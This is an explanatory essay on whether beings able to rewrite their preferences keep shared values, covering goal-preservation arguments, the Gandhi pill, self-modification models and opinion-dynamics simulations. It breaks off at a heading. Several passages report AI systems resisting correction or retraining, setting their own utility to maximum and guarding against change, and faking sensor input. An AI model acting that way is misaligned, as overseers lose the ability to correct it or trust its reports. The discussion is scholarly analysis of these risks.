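# Whether shared values can last among beings that can change their own preferences

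## What the question asks

People who live together usually share some values, and those values probably last partly because people can't do much to change what they want. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked whether a population could keep any shared values if all its members could rewrite their own preferences. They have also asked whether the members could at least keep common rules for dealing with one another if they couldn't keep shared values, and whether somebody could make them all want the same things and prevent them from changing.

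Imagine a settlement of 1,000 beings. When it is founded, they all want nobody in it to suffer and the old forest around it to stay standing, and they want each of these for its own sake. They also agree on how much each matters, so given any two possible futures, all 1,000 prefer the same one. Each being can rewrite any of its preferences, including these two. It doesn't matter much whether the beings are humans with very good brain technology, uploads (minds copied from a brain onto a computer), or artificial agents.

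### Three things that "lasting" can mean

The question of whether the settlement's values will last combines three questions. The first is whether a single being still wants, a century later, what it wanted at the founding. The second is whether all members rank futures alike at a given moment, whatever that ranking has become. The third is whether the founders' values are still the settlement's values, meaning that most members hold them and act on them.

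One being can keep its values even when the population no longer shares them. Suppose 999 of the beings rewrite themselves, each in a different direction, and one, Ada, changes nothing. Ada still holds the founders' values, but no one else does.

Or suppose all 1,000 meet, decide that music matters and forests don't, and rewrite their preferences in the same way at the same time. They still agree as fully as before, but no individual has kept its values, and the founders' values are gone.

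The founders' values can survive while everything else fails, though this is less obvious. Suppose that each year a different 100 of the 1,000 members try out some other set of values, then change back. Within ten years, every member has given up the founders' values at some point, and there has been no day when the whole settlement agreed. But on any given day, 900 members held the founders' values.

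If all 1,000 beings keep their values and nobody joins or leaves, agreement and content stay the same too, but the converse does not hold. Real populations have births, deaths and copies, though. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) set out the conditions for a population's original values to survive over very long periods. Either the first members never die and never change, or they reproduce almost entirely in ways that pass on their preferences undiluted. If members sometimes switch to other values, at least as many must switch back. The settlement with the rotating 100 meets that last condition exactly. If one fewer being returned each year than left, the founders' values would lose their majority in 400 years.

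### Preferences, values and rules

A final preference is for something a being wants for its own sake, and an instrumental preference is for something it wants as a means. A being's values are its final preferences taken together. The settlers want the forest to stand for its own sake, and they want firebreaks as a means of protecting it. If a forester shows them that the firebreaks do more harm than good, they will stop wanting firebreaks, but their values will not change. Bostrom (2012) made the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, and that any reason it has to guard its goals against change applies only to its final goals.

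The distinction matters because a lot of what looks like shared values is agreement about means. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, gives an example. Hedonists think pleasure is what makes a life go well, while preference-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what one wants. Both will normally recommend good health, but neither counts health as good in itself. Two such people could vote the same way on hospitals for decades without sharing any values.

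Preference modification is a deliberate change by a being to its own final preferences. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave this a precise form. Their agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each course that events might have taken so far, with higher numbers for the ones it likes better. The agent acts in steps, and each action has two parts:

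a_t = (ă_t, u_{t+1})

Here ă_t is what the agent does to the outside world at step t, and u_{t+1} is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself is one that picks u_{t+1} = u_t, so in this model keeping one's values is a choice the agent makes again at every step. This describes the 1,000 settlers fairly well too.

Some changes only look like preference modification. Someone may discover what they wanted all along, which changes their beliefs about their values but not the values themselves. Or their values may shift gradually without anyone choosing the overall result, which is called value drift. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem content to let this happen, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their final goals are.

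Shared values are final preferences that rank outcomes the same way for every member of a population. Two people can therefore state their preferences in the same words without sharing a value. Suppose Ada and her neighbour Ben each have a single final preference, which each would state as "my own wealth". Ada prefers a future in which she is rich and Ben is poor to one in which he is rich and she is poor, and Ben prefers the reverse. Their rankings are opposed because "my" refers to a different person in each case. Even a perfect copy of Ada would presumably want wealth for the copy. If Ben instead wanted Ada to be wealthy, he and Ada would share a value.

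Bostrom gave a more vivid version in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). Two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first then extends his by 20 metres. No amount of economic growth will satisfy them both.

Similar wants can help people or bring them into conflict, depending on the good in question. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2009, pointed out that people who like the same hiking trails get in one another's way, while people who like the same food help one another, because local shops will stock more of it. Beings with shared values, by contrast, agree on which outcome would be best, though they can still quarrel about the facts or about who should do which job.

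Common rules, also called interaction protocols, are rules for dealing with one another that the parties can follow while wanting different things. Examples are property, contract, non-aggression and some way of settling disputes. Ada and Ben can't agree on who should be rich, but they can both stay off each other's land and take their disputes to the same judge.

The line between rules and values blurs when a being values obeying the rules. A commenter under Hanson's post treated respect for the law as one more value that a designer could build into a robot, and wondered why a designer who could do that would stop there. The commenter has a point, since a being might want to obey the law for its own sake, which would make obedience one of its final preferences. But "that I obey the law" is like "my own wealth" in that each being's preference is about itself. If a thousand beings each want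 only to obey the law themselves, they have similar preferences but not a shared value. To share one, each must also care, in the same way, whether the others obey.

### What the power to change is like

Everitt and colleagues let their agent make any change to its goals at any time, and they acknowledge that this overestimates what a real agent could do. A real agent's ability to change itself would have limits, and four features of those limits greatly affect whether the settlement lasts.

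The simplest factor is how much money or time it takes to change a preference. If a change takes a year's income or a month in bed, a being will want a strong reason to make it. If it is free and takes a second, a passing mood is enough. Change may also be easier for some than for others, so that the rich or the technically skilled can change often while everyone else keeps the same preferences.

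Reversing a change requires the technical means and, less obviously, a motive. The settlement may be able to restore any earlier state of any mind. But a being that has stopped caring about the forest may see no reason to start again, which is a problem for the 100 members who are supposed to change back at the end of their year. Bostrom suggested what he called safety pacts, in which a being, before changing itself, gives agents it trusts the power to undo the change if they believe its earlier self would not have approved of the result. An upload could even appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with authority to reverse the change within some interval. That seems a good idea, but in the settlement the overseers can rewrite themselves too, so the pact depends on their own values staying stable.

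Another issue is precision, meaning whether a being can change one preference without changing the others. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying minds about as reliable as anyone likes. He is much less confident that preferences would stay stable as a mind grows, because learning, new mental capacities, and parts borrowed from other minds could interact in ways nobody can predict. A being that only meant to improve its memory might change its preferences too.

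The last feature is observability, the degree to which others can tell what a being's preferences really are. Bostrom imagined auditing firms that would check a client's attributes by direct inspection. But an inspection goes out of date quickly when beings can change their own preferences. A being that opened its mind to its neighbours on Monday can rewrite itself on Tuesday, so the neighbours need to see changes as they happen, or at least to know that none has happened since they last looked. The features also combine, since a being whose changes were easy, reversible and hidden could adopt the founders' values for an inspection and drop them afterwards.

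People today have some power over what they want, but it does badly on nearly all of this. Habit is cheap but slow, and it often changes what someone does long before it changes what they want, if it ever does. Upbringing goes deeper, but parents do it to children, so it hardly counts as a being changing its own preferences. Therapy takes time and money and is mostly aimed at fears, beliefs and behaviour. Drugs can act within the hour, but they tend to shift mood or appetite across the board, and no drug can make someone care 10% more about forests. Other people can mostly observe a change in someone's preferences only through what that person says and does. Everitt and colleagues describe what people can do at present as "crude modifications".

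Bostrom gives an example that may be the closest thing to preference modification in ordinary life. Someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They have chosen a roughly predictable change in their final preferences. Having a child is also expensive and nearly irreversible, and it brings many other changes at the same time.

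The opposite extreme is what Bostrom has more recently called a "plastic utopia", in which, as The Independent describes it, technology would let people set their bodies and mental states however they liked. The 1,000 settlers live near that extreme. All the societies that historians have studied are near the other, so evidence from human history should carry less weight when applied to the settlement.

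### Where the question comes from

Writers came to the question from different starting points within a few years of one another. Bostrom's 2004 paper, which had circulated as a draft in 2001, was about selection, in which a value becomes more or less common because its holders grow, copy themselves or gain resources faster or slower than others do. He asked whether competition among future minds could remove everything people now care about, even while intelligence and complexity kept increasing. He gave three reasons for doubting that a free market would protect what people care about, one of which was that the first population's values might not last.

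The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) started with a single agent in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He claimed that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency now often called goal preservation. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) described changing one's own software as a very sensitive step, because a mistake that altered the system's goals would ruin its whole future, judged by its current goals.

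Hanson's 2009 post responded to a workshop he had just attended, where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked the greater importance of a law that all sides could accept.

Five views have grown up around these questions, and each of them comes down to a forecast about the settlement:

- Rational beings keep the values they have, so most of the 1,000 will leave their final preferences alone even though they could change them.
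- Values drift apart, and small differences in experience and in self-change will sooner or later leave the settlement with many sets of values in place of one.
- Reflection leads to common principles, so that beings who think long enough and well enough will converge (move towards the same values) wherever they have wandered in the meantime.
- Common rules can replace common values, and the settlers can live together in peace and trade with one another without agreeing about what is worth wanting.
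- Uniformity can be imposed, at least by what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no rival able to threaten it.

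## The view that rational beings keep the values they have

The simplest forecast for the settlement is that hardly anyone will use the power to rewrite their values. A being that wants the old forest to stand can see that if it stopped wanting this, it would stop protecting the forest. So it has a reason to leave that preference alone, and it has the same sort of reason for every other final preference it holds. Omohundro gave the best-known version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

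1. An intelligent being has goals, and it takes the actions that it expects to serve them best.
2. Rewriting itself is one of those actions, so it judges a rewrite as it judges anything else, by the expected effect on the goals it has now.
3. After a change of goals it will act on the new ones, possibly for the rest of its existence.
4. Almost any goal does better if a capable being keeps working for it. So, judged by the being's present goals, a future in which it works for something else will nearly always look worse.

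If all four are true, the being will refuse to change its goals and will try to stop others from changing them. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them, it will go from serving its old goal to working against it.

The usual example is Gandhi. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would go on to murder people if he took it, and he thinks that would be bad. He refuses even though the later Gandhi might be delighted with his new life. The argument doesn't depend on Gandhi being good, because a machine that only wants to make paperclips would, for the same reason, refuse a change that made it stop wanting them.

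The argument assumes that beings have definite goals to protect, and Omohundro thinks they will come to have them. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off by their own standards. Others could also exploit them. A being that can inspect and rewrite itself will want to remove such weaknesses, and Omohundro argues that it will end up with a single utility function and then guard it.

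Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be there unless something counteracts it, so the three exceptions he gives don't refute him. A being might have a goal about its own stored goal, such as wanting its stored utility function to read zero for as long as possible. If its values took up too much storage, it might delete the parts it never expected to use. Or it might add a taste for revenge to its values and let others see it, to deter attacks. Omohundro treats all three as odd cases. The revenge case seems less odd for 1,000 beings living side by side than for a machine on its own, since beings with neighbours may often gain by changing their preferences to win cooperation.

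### Three ways of judging a change

The second step of the argument most needs defending. A being that judged a rewrite of its preferences by how pleased it would be afterwards might happily take the pill. Everitt and colleagues proved what follows from different ways of judging, using their model in which every action also determines the next utility function.

Their agents all try to make a sum of future utilities as large as possible. Each later step counts for a little less than the one before, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If h_k stands for everything that has happened up to step k, an agent at step t can work out the value of its options in three ways:

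- Hedonistic: u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …
- Ignorant: u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + …, expecting to go on choosing as it does now
- Realistic: u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + …, expecting its later selves to choose by whatever utility function they then have

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will hold at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both score the whole future with the utility function they hold now, but only the realistic agent predicts how a rewrite will affect its own later behaviour.

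Suppose Ada can either look after the forest (life A) or compose music (life B). She now rates A at 10 and B at 4. Someone offers to change her preferences so that she would rate B at 100 and therefore choose it.

| How Ada judges | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | What she does | What she gets, by her present preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Accepts | 4 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 4 |
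| Realistic | 10 | 4 | Refuses | 10 |

The ignorant Ada values both options at 10 because she assumes that she will look after the forest whatever happens to her preferences. She has no reason to accept or refuse the change, so she might accept it by accident and then spend her life composing.

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. For hedonistic agents, no plan does better than switching to a utility function that gives every possible outcome the maximum utility of 1. If γ is 0.95, this gives a total of 20, the highest any agent could reach. So if 100 is the top of Ada's scale, the hedonistic Ada doesn't need life B. She could stay where she is and rewrite herself to rate every life at 100.

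The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it send a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, after which it no longer cares about chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving, so that nobody can change it back.

A theorem shows that an ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in how they rewrite the agent. It may therefore damage itself at any time without seeing anything wrong.

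For realistic agents the result is much better. If the agent starts out choosing optimally, then every later version of it will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as the ones the original would have chosen:

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here π₁ is the agent's original way of choosing, π_t is its way of choosing at step t, and Q₁ is the value of an action judged realistically by the agent's original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to think faster, but its rewrites won't make its behaviour worse by its original standard. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that an agent could choose optimally without ever changing itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues showed that, for realistic agents, no optimal way of choosing leads to behaviour that is worse by the original standard. They concluded that the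 ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

The guarantee covers only the path the agent actually takes. The agent might rewrite itself so that it would behave terribly in situations it could have reached only by choosing differently, but that seems harmless enough.

A more important limit is that the theorem describes what realistic agents do but gives no reason to think the settlers are realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. A being that judges everything by its present values and makes no mistakes will serve those values. The argument's opponents can accept the theorem and say that real beings make mistakes, or that they sometimes care about how things will look to them later.

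Even a realistic being may agree to change its values if it gets enough in return. Suppose that whoever wants Ada to change also offers to plant new forest elsewhere, and that she rates this at 7 by her present preferences. Accepting is now worth 4 + 7 = 11, which is more than the 10 from refusing, so she accepts. The view predicts that beings will refuse to change their values for nothing, but it leaves open what they would do if offered something they value.

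### Small steps and limited foresight

Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, showed how accepting a good price could lead to disaster. His Gandhi refuses the murder pill even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives, so he takes the pill. He takes four more on the same terms. The original Gandhi would have wanted to stop there, because 95% is the lowest level at which he is sure he would still live as a pacifist.

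But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original Gandhi's reluctance to kill, and he thinks 90% would be fine too. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing everyone he meets, which would have horrified the original Gandhi.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the series only leads to murder if Gandhi looks at one pill at a time, and a Gandhi with perfect foresight would know from the start how many he would take. Suppose he counts the good that each million does as 1, thinks the first five pills carry no real risk, and counts the murders at the end of the series as −1,000. If he knew he would stop at five, taking the pills would be worth 5 to him. If he knew he would go on to a hundred, it would be worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, and he should refuse the first one.

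If Gandhi refuses the first pill, he also gives up five million dollars that he could have had safely. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a fixed stopping point in advance and give himself a strong reason not to pass it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The stopping point has to stand out, as a round number does. Alexander gives the example of someone playing a computer game in the evening who decides to stop at midnight. If they play past midnight, 12:10 is no more natural a place to stop than 12:20, and they may well play until morning.

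The remedy is good, but less secure in the settlement. The 95% Gandhi already wants to draw a new line at 90%. The threat to his possessions works only as long as he wants them, and a being that can rewrite itself could remove that desire first. The friend might rewrite himself too. For many settlers, the line that stands out most will be to make no changes at all, and they may decide that this is worth the money they give up.

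Beings can be tempted to change their preferences in small steps, even when nobody pays them to. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagined someone who finds permanent bliss unappealing. On a bad day, this person adjusts their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then doesn't seem so bad, and they adjust their brain slightly more. They can make another adjustment any day for the rest of their life.

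Imperfect beings face a further problem, because they can damage their values without meaning to. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that Everitt and colleagues' reassuring result does not hold for agents with limited rationality. They studied agents that don't always choose the best action, have goals that don't quite match human values, have an inaccurate picture of their surroundings, or give the wrong weight to the future. When such agents can modify themselves, their performance may worsen exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them. The severity depends on the type and size of the imperfection.

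Small losses compound quickly. If each rewrite kept 99% of a being's previous performance, 69 rewrites would cut that performance in half. So a slightly careless settler that wants to keep its values might do best to rewrite itself very rarely, even when each improvement looks worth having. The settlers that most want to improve themselves are then the most likely to lose their values.

### Goals that need interpreting

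The argument also assumes that a being's present goals are clear enough to judge a change by. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, objects that the claim needs more assumptions than he states, and tests it against people. If an AI could have any human motivation, then humans should show the drives he predicts for AIs. But people don't maximise expected utility. They don't often try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it.

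A defender could reply that people have very little power to change themselves, and that beings with more power would tidy up their preferences and then protect them. I think the problem with this reply is the tidying.

 

The person with circular preferences about cities can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Each reversal gives a different ranking: Memphis first and Chicago last, New York first and Memphis last, or Chicago first and New York last. The person can't use their present preferences to choose among these rankings, because those preferences are what needs fixing. If all 1,000 settlers began with the same circular preferences and each fixed them alone, they could end up in three groups with different rankings, even though none of them had meant to change their values.

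Even a consistent goal can stop making sense when a being learns more about the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. The agent can't tell how well it is meeting its goal until it has translated the goal into the new terms.

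De Blanc proposed a way to make such translations and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

His method looks for the translation between the two pictures that makes their predictions about the agent's moves and about what it will see match as closely as possible. He measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and a program searched for the translation with the smallest total. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the new middle place with each of the two old inner places with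 a probability of about one half. The agent kept its goal, since only the right end of the new corridor had any value.

But the agent had an easy goal. If it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would have made the second place in the new corridor worth 1 and the middle place worth about 0.5. The agent would then half-want to stand somewhere it hadn't known existed, and it's hard to say whether it would have kept its goal or acquired a new one. De Blanc's program also produced several different translations, depending on its random starting point, and he picked the best. He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models of the world.

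Something similar could happen to the settlers, who want nobody in the settlement to suffer. If they came to believe that minds exist in degrees, or that two copies running in perfect step are one mind, they would have to decide whom "nobody" covers. Even settlers who started with the same value and learned the same facts could disagree about what they had originally wanted. The advice to keep one's goals wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each side could claim to be keeping the old goal.

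Defining a being's goals in terms of what it perceives avoids the problem, since it will go on having perceptions whatever it learns about physics. Everitt and colleagues do this in their model, where utility functions score histories of actions and perceptions. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because perceptions are only a stand-in for what is happening in the world, and an agent might tamper with them. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule out such tampering. Their chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard so that it appeared to be winning. Similarly, a settler that only wanted to see a forest could keep that value for ever and satisfy it by looking at a picture.

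### Whether the present self should decide

So far the question has been whether beings can keep their values if they try. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asked whether a rational being should always make its choices by its present values. His summary of the case, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), starts with choices that predictably change what people want, such as having a child (Bostrom's example) or emigrating. Research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that people who emigrate will probably take on some of the values of their new country.

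Pettigrew, who was himself deciding whether to adopt a child, proposed that a person in this position should think of themselves as a group of selves with different values. The present self decides for the whole group for a while, then hands that power to the next self. Since its decisions affect the later selves, it has something like a moral duty to give their values some weight, though it may give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices to put it where it is. The exact weights are an open question. Because the later selves' values count, it can be rational to adopt a child that one doesn't currently want.

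This makes a large difference to Ada. If she refuses the change, she will live life A, which she rates at 10. If she accepts, she will live life B, which she now rates at 4 and would later rate at 100. Suppose she gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest. Accepting is then worth

4(1 − w) + 100w = 4 + 96w

which is more than 10 whenever w is more than 1/16. So Ada should accept the change if she gives her later self even 7% of the say.

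The calculation assumes that a point on the later Ada's scale means as much as a point on the present Ada's, and it isn't clear what would make that true. The power to rewrite oneself makes this problem worse. A person thinking about adoption can expect one fairly predictable kind of later self, but Ada could create almost any later self. She could become someone who rates sitting in an empty room at 100. If her present preferences rate that at 0, accepting is worth 100w, and a weight of just over a tenth would be enough to make her accept. Pettigrew was writing about children and emigration, where nothing like this can happen. In the settlement, his proposal would need some rule about which possible selves count, or it would lead to much the same result as hedonistic judging.

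A defender of goal preservation might reply that Ada's concern for her later self is just one of her present preferences, so she would still be acting on her current values. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't apply to her, because Everitt and colleagues assumed that an agent's utility depends on what happens in the world and never on which utility function the agent holds. A being violates this assumption if it cares whether its later self gets whatever it then wants, or if it wants to become a more loving person. Many people have preferences like these, and economists such as Douglas Bernheim have built models of people who choose their own preferences.

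Trained AI models offer a rough test of whether goal preservation happens in practice, and studies from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. Some models made choices consistent enough to fit a utility function, and some acted to protect their existing preferences when they had reason to expect retraining. Other models did not, and the results often depended on details of the set-up. It is hard to tell whether a model that resists retraining is protecting a goal or imitating behaviour from its training text.

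### Keeping disagreements

If the view is right, and all the settlers are careful, far-sighted and determined to keep their values, then the 1,000 founders, who agreed completely, will go on agreeing. But the argument would work equally well if 600 had wanted to keep the forest and 400 had wanted to clear it for concert halls. Each side would refuse any change that moved it towards the other, unless it got enough in return, and after 1,000 years the split would still be 600 to 400.

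Mistaken values would last as well. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a designer gives a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. Similarly, an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what to value may rewrite itself to stop learning. If the 400 wanted concert halls because of an error at the founding, they would have the same reason to guard that preference as the 600 have to guard theirs.

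## The view that values drift apart

The 1,000 settlers will keep agreeing only if their values stay the same, and even careful beings' values can change in several ways. A rewrite can go wrong, an old goal may need a new interpretation, or someone may accept a small change for a good price, as Gandhi did with his first pills. People who expect values to drift apart think such changes will keep happening, mostly go in different directions, and eventually add up.

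Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue for something like this in their Forethought essay on moral convergence. They think that today's agreement about values is weak evidence of what people would want after long reflection. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles in directions that differ by only one degree, they will end up 2.8 kilometres apart. They think humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so nobody's values have had a chance to move far from anybody else's.

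They also think that people agree partly because anyone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate. Outward conformity then tends to change what people believe. Their example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If the settlers come to need one another less, they will have less reason to conform.

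Technology would let people's values drift much further apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people will stay roughly as they are, others will enhance their bodies and minds, and others will upload themselves and then self-modify into "one of a million different forms". Each may also take advice from a different AI system. Better technology also makes old disagreements matter more. A hedonist and a preference-satisfaction theorist can both vote for hospitals today, but a hedonist with enough technology might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. The preference-satisfaction theorist might think that life worth very little.

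The image of the two walkers fits only if nothing draws them towards the same destination, and people who expect reflection to produce agreement think something does. The image also doesn't show how fast values would drift apart, or whether living together would prevent it.

### How fast random steps separate two beings

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as partly a random walk, meaning a series of steps in random directions. Suppose d numbers describe a being's values, each measuring how much it cares about one thing, such as the forest or music. At every step, each number changes by a random amount that averages zero and has variance s² (the average squared change). All the changes are independent.

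Variances of independent changes add up, so after t steps each of Ada's numbers has a variance of s²t. The gap between her number and Ben's has twice that variance, because both of them have been moving. Adding up all d numbers gives:

expected squared distance between Ada and Ben = 2ds²t

With ten numbers and s = 1, the average squared distance is 2,000 after 100 steps, so Ada and Ben are typically about 45 apart. After 400 steps it is 8,000, and they are typically about 89 apart. The typical distance doubles each time the number of steps quadruples.

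People taking random steps move apart much more slowly than people walking in straight lines. After a hundred miles, two people walking straight would be about 16,000 times as far apart as they were after 10 metres, but two people taking random steps would be only about 127 times as far apart. If the settlers took enough care to make their accidental changes a tenth as large, they would take 100 times as long to get equally far apart. But the distance keeps growing for any s above zero, so the settlers can prevent drift only by making no random changes at all.

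### A pull towards the average

The settlers live together, so they will probably influence one another. Suppose that at each step every being also moves a fraction k of the way towards the group's current average. The gap between Ada and Ben then shrinks by that fraction before the new random changes are added. If V is the expected squared gap on one of the d numbers:

V(t+1) = (1 − k)²V(t) + 2s²

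V stops growing when it equals 2s² / (1 − (1 − k)²). With k = 0.1, this is 2s²/0.19, or about 10.5s². Without the pull, Ada and Ben would get that far apart in a little over five steps. With the pull, they are most of the way there after ten steps, and the expected gap hardly grows after that. So a fairly weak tendency to follow the group is enough to keep the settlers roughly in agreement for ever.

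But what they agree on can still change. The pulls don't move the group's average, because the beings above it move down by exactly as much in total as the beings below it move up. Only the random changes move the average, and its variance on each number is s²t/N, where N is the size of the group. The table gives expected squared distances on one number for a group of 1,000 beings, in units of s².

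| Steps | Two beings with no pull | Two beings with k = 0.1 | Average from where it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 10.5 | 1,000 |

After about 10,500 steps, the average is typically as far from the founders' values as two members are from each other. That takes 10,500 years at one step a year, or 29 years at one step a day. A stronger pull would bring the members closer together without slowing the average's drift. The settlers could therefore confirm every day that they still agreed with each other while gradually losing everything the founders cared about.

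The average moves this slowly only because the random changes are independent and mostly cancel out. If the settlers read the same books or use the same adviser, their changes will be correlated. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two settlers' changes, the average's variance grows by about 0.101s² per step instead of 0.001s², about 100 times as fast. The settlers stay slightly closer together than they would with independent changes, and in about 94 steps the average gets as far from the founders' values as the settlers are from each other.

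The settlers could avoid most of this by following a fixed record of the founders' values instead of one another. With the same pull of 0.1 towards the record, the variance of the average would never exceed about 0.005s². In a related model of social influence by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, each agent stays attached to its initial opinion to some degree. But the settlers can also rewrite their attachment to the record.

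### Influence that stops at a distance

A pull towards the average assumes that everyone listens to everyone, however far apart they are. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, studied what happens when agents listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. Each agent's opinion is a number, and at each step the agent adopts the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own:

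x_i(t+1) = average of all x_j(t) with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

The simulation started with 625 agents holding random opinions between 0 and 1. Each agent was influenced only by opinions within a distance ε of its own. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions survived. With 0.15 the agents formed two camps, and with 0.25 they all agreed. Each run settled in under 15 steps. Repeating the simulation 50 times for each of 40 values of ε produced the same general pattern, with many opinions giving way to two camps and then to consensus as ε increased.

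Two camps can form even when everyone starts within reach of a neighbour. For example, suppose six beings start at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with ε = 1. The beings at the ends move inwards first, because they have neighbours on only one side. They draw the next ones in, and the two in the middle start moving apart towards the groups forming on either side. After five steps the gap in the middle is 1.21, which is wider than ε, so the two groups no longer influence each other. One step later, three beings are at 1.67 and three at 3.33, where they stay. Hegselmann and Krause noted that five beings spaced in the same way would have reached agreement.

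In this model, groups that split never rejoin. Listening to a wider range of opinions (a larger ε) usually helps agents reach consensus, but *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case, found by Hegselmann, where a slightly larger ε turned a consensus into five clusters.

The settlers all start at the same point, so this rule alone would leave them there. But random drift could take some of them out of reach, and the pull that held the group together would not act across the gap. If the settlement split into two groups of 500, the expected squared gap between their averages would grow by 0.004s² per step on each number, with no limit. The groups would eventually drift back within reach of each other by chance if values vary along only one or two dimensions, but with three or more they may never do so.

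A being that can rewrite its values can presumably also choose how far others influence it. A settler that wanted to keep its values might set its ε to zero so that nobody else could change them. But then others' influence would no longer correct its own random errors, and if every settler did this, their values would again drift apart without limit.

How quickly a being closes its mind also affects whether it comes to agree with others. Hegselmann and Krause gave an example with two agents. Suppose Ada never changes her view, and at step t Ben moves a fraction 1/t of the way towards her. He listens less and less, but he still ends up agreeing with her. If the fraction is 1/t² instead, he stops listening too soon and ends up only halfway between her view and the one he held at step 2.

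If the settlers choose different distances, they might never reach a stable result. If they all choose the same distance ε, the process always stops after a finite number of steps, with the final clusters more than ε apart, as *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) recounts. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) gives an example with six agents that never stabilizes, although many researchers had expected that unequal distances would also lead to a stable result. Two of the agents sit at 0 and 1 and hear almost nobody. Two start near 0.14 and 0.86 and hear anyone within 0.25, and the last two start at 0.4 and 0.6 and hear anyone within 0.59.

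The agent near 0.14 at first hears only itself and the one at 0, so it moves towards 0. The agent near 0.86 does the same in reverse, until the agent at 0.4 can no longer hear it. The agent at 0.4 then drops to about 0.25, close enough to draw its lower neighbour back up. After a few steps it can hear the far side again and jumps back to 0.4. The pattern repeats every ten steps for ever. The starting positions had to be chosen carefully, so this probably isn't typical. Unequal distances can also help agents agree, since in some simulations a mix of open-minded and closed-minded agents reached consensus where either kind alone would have split.

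### Choosing an outlook partly by its own standards

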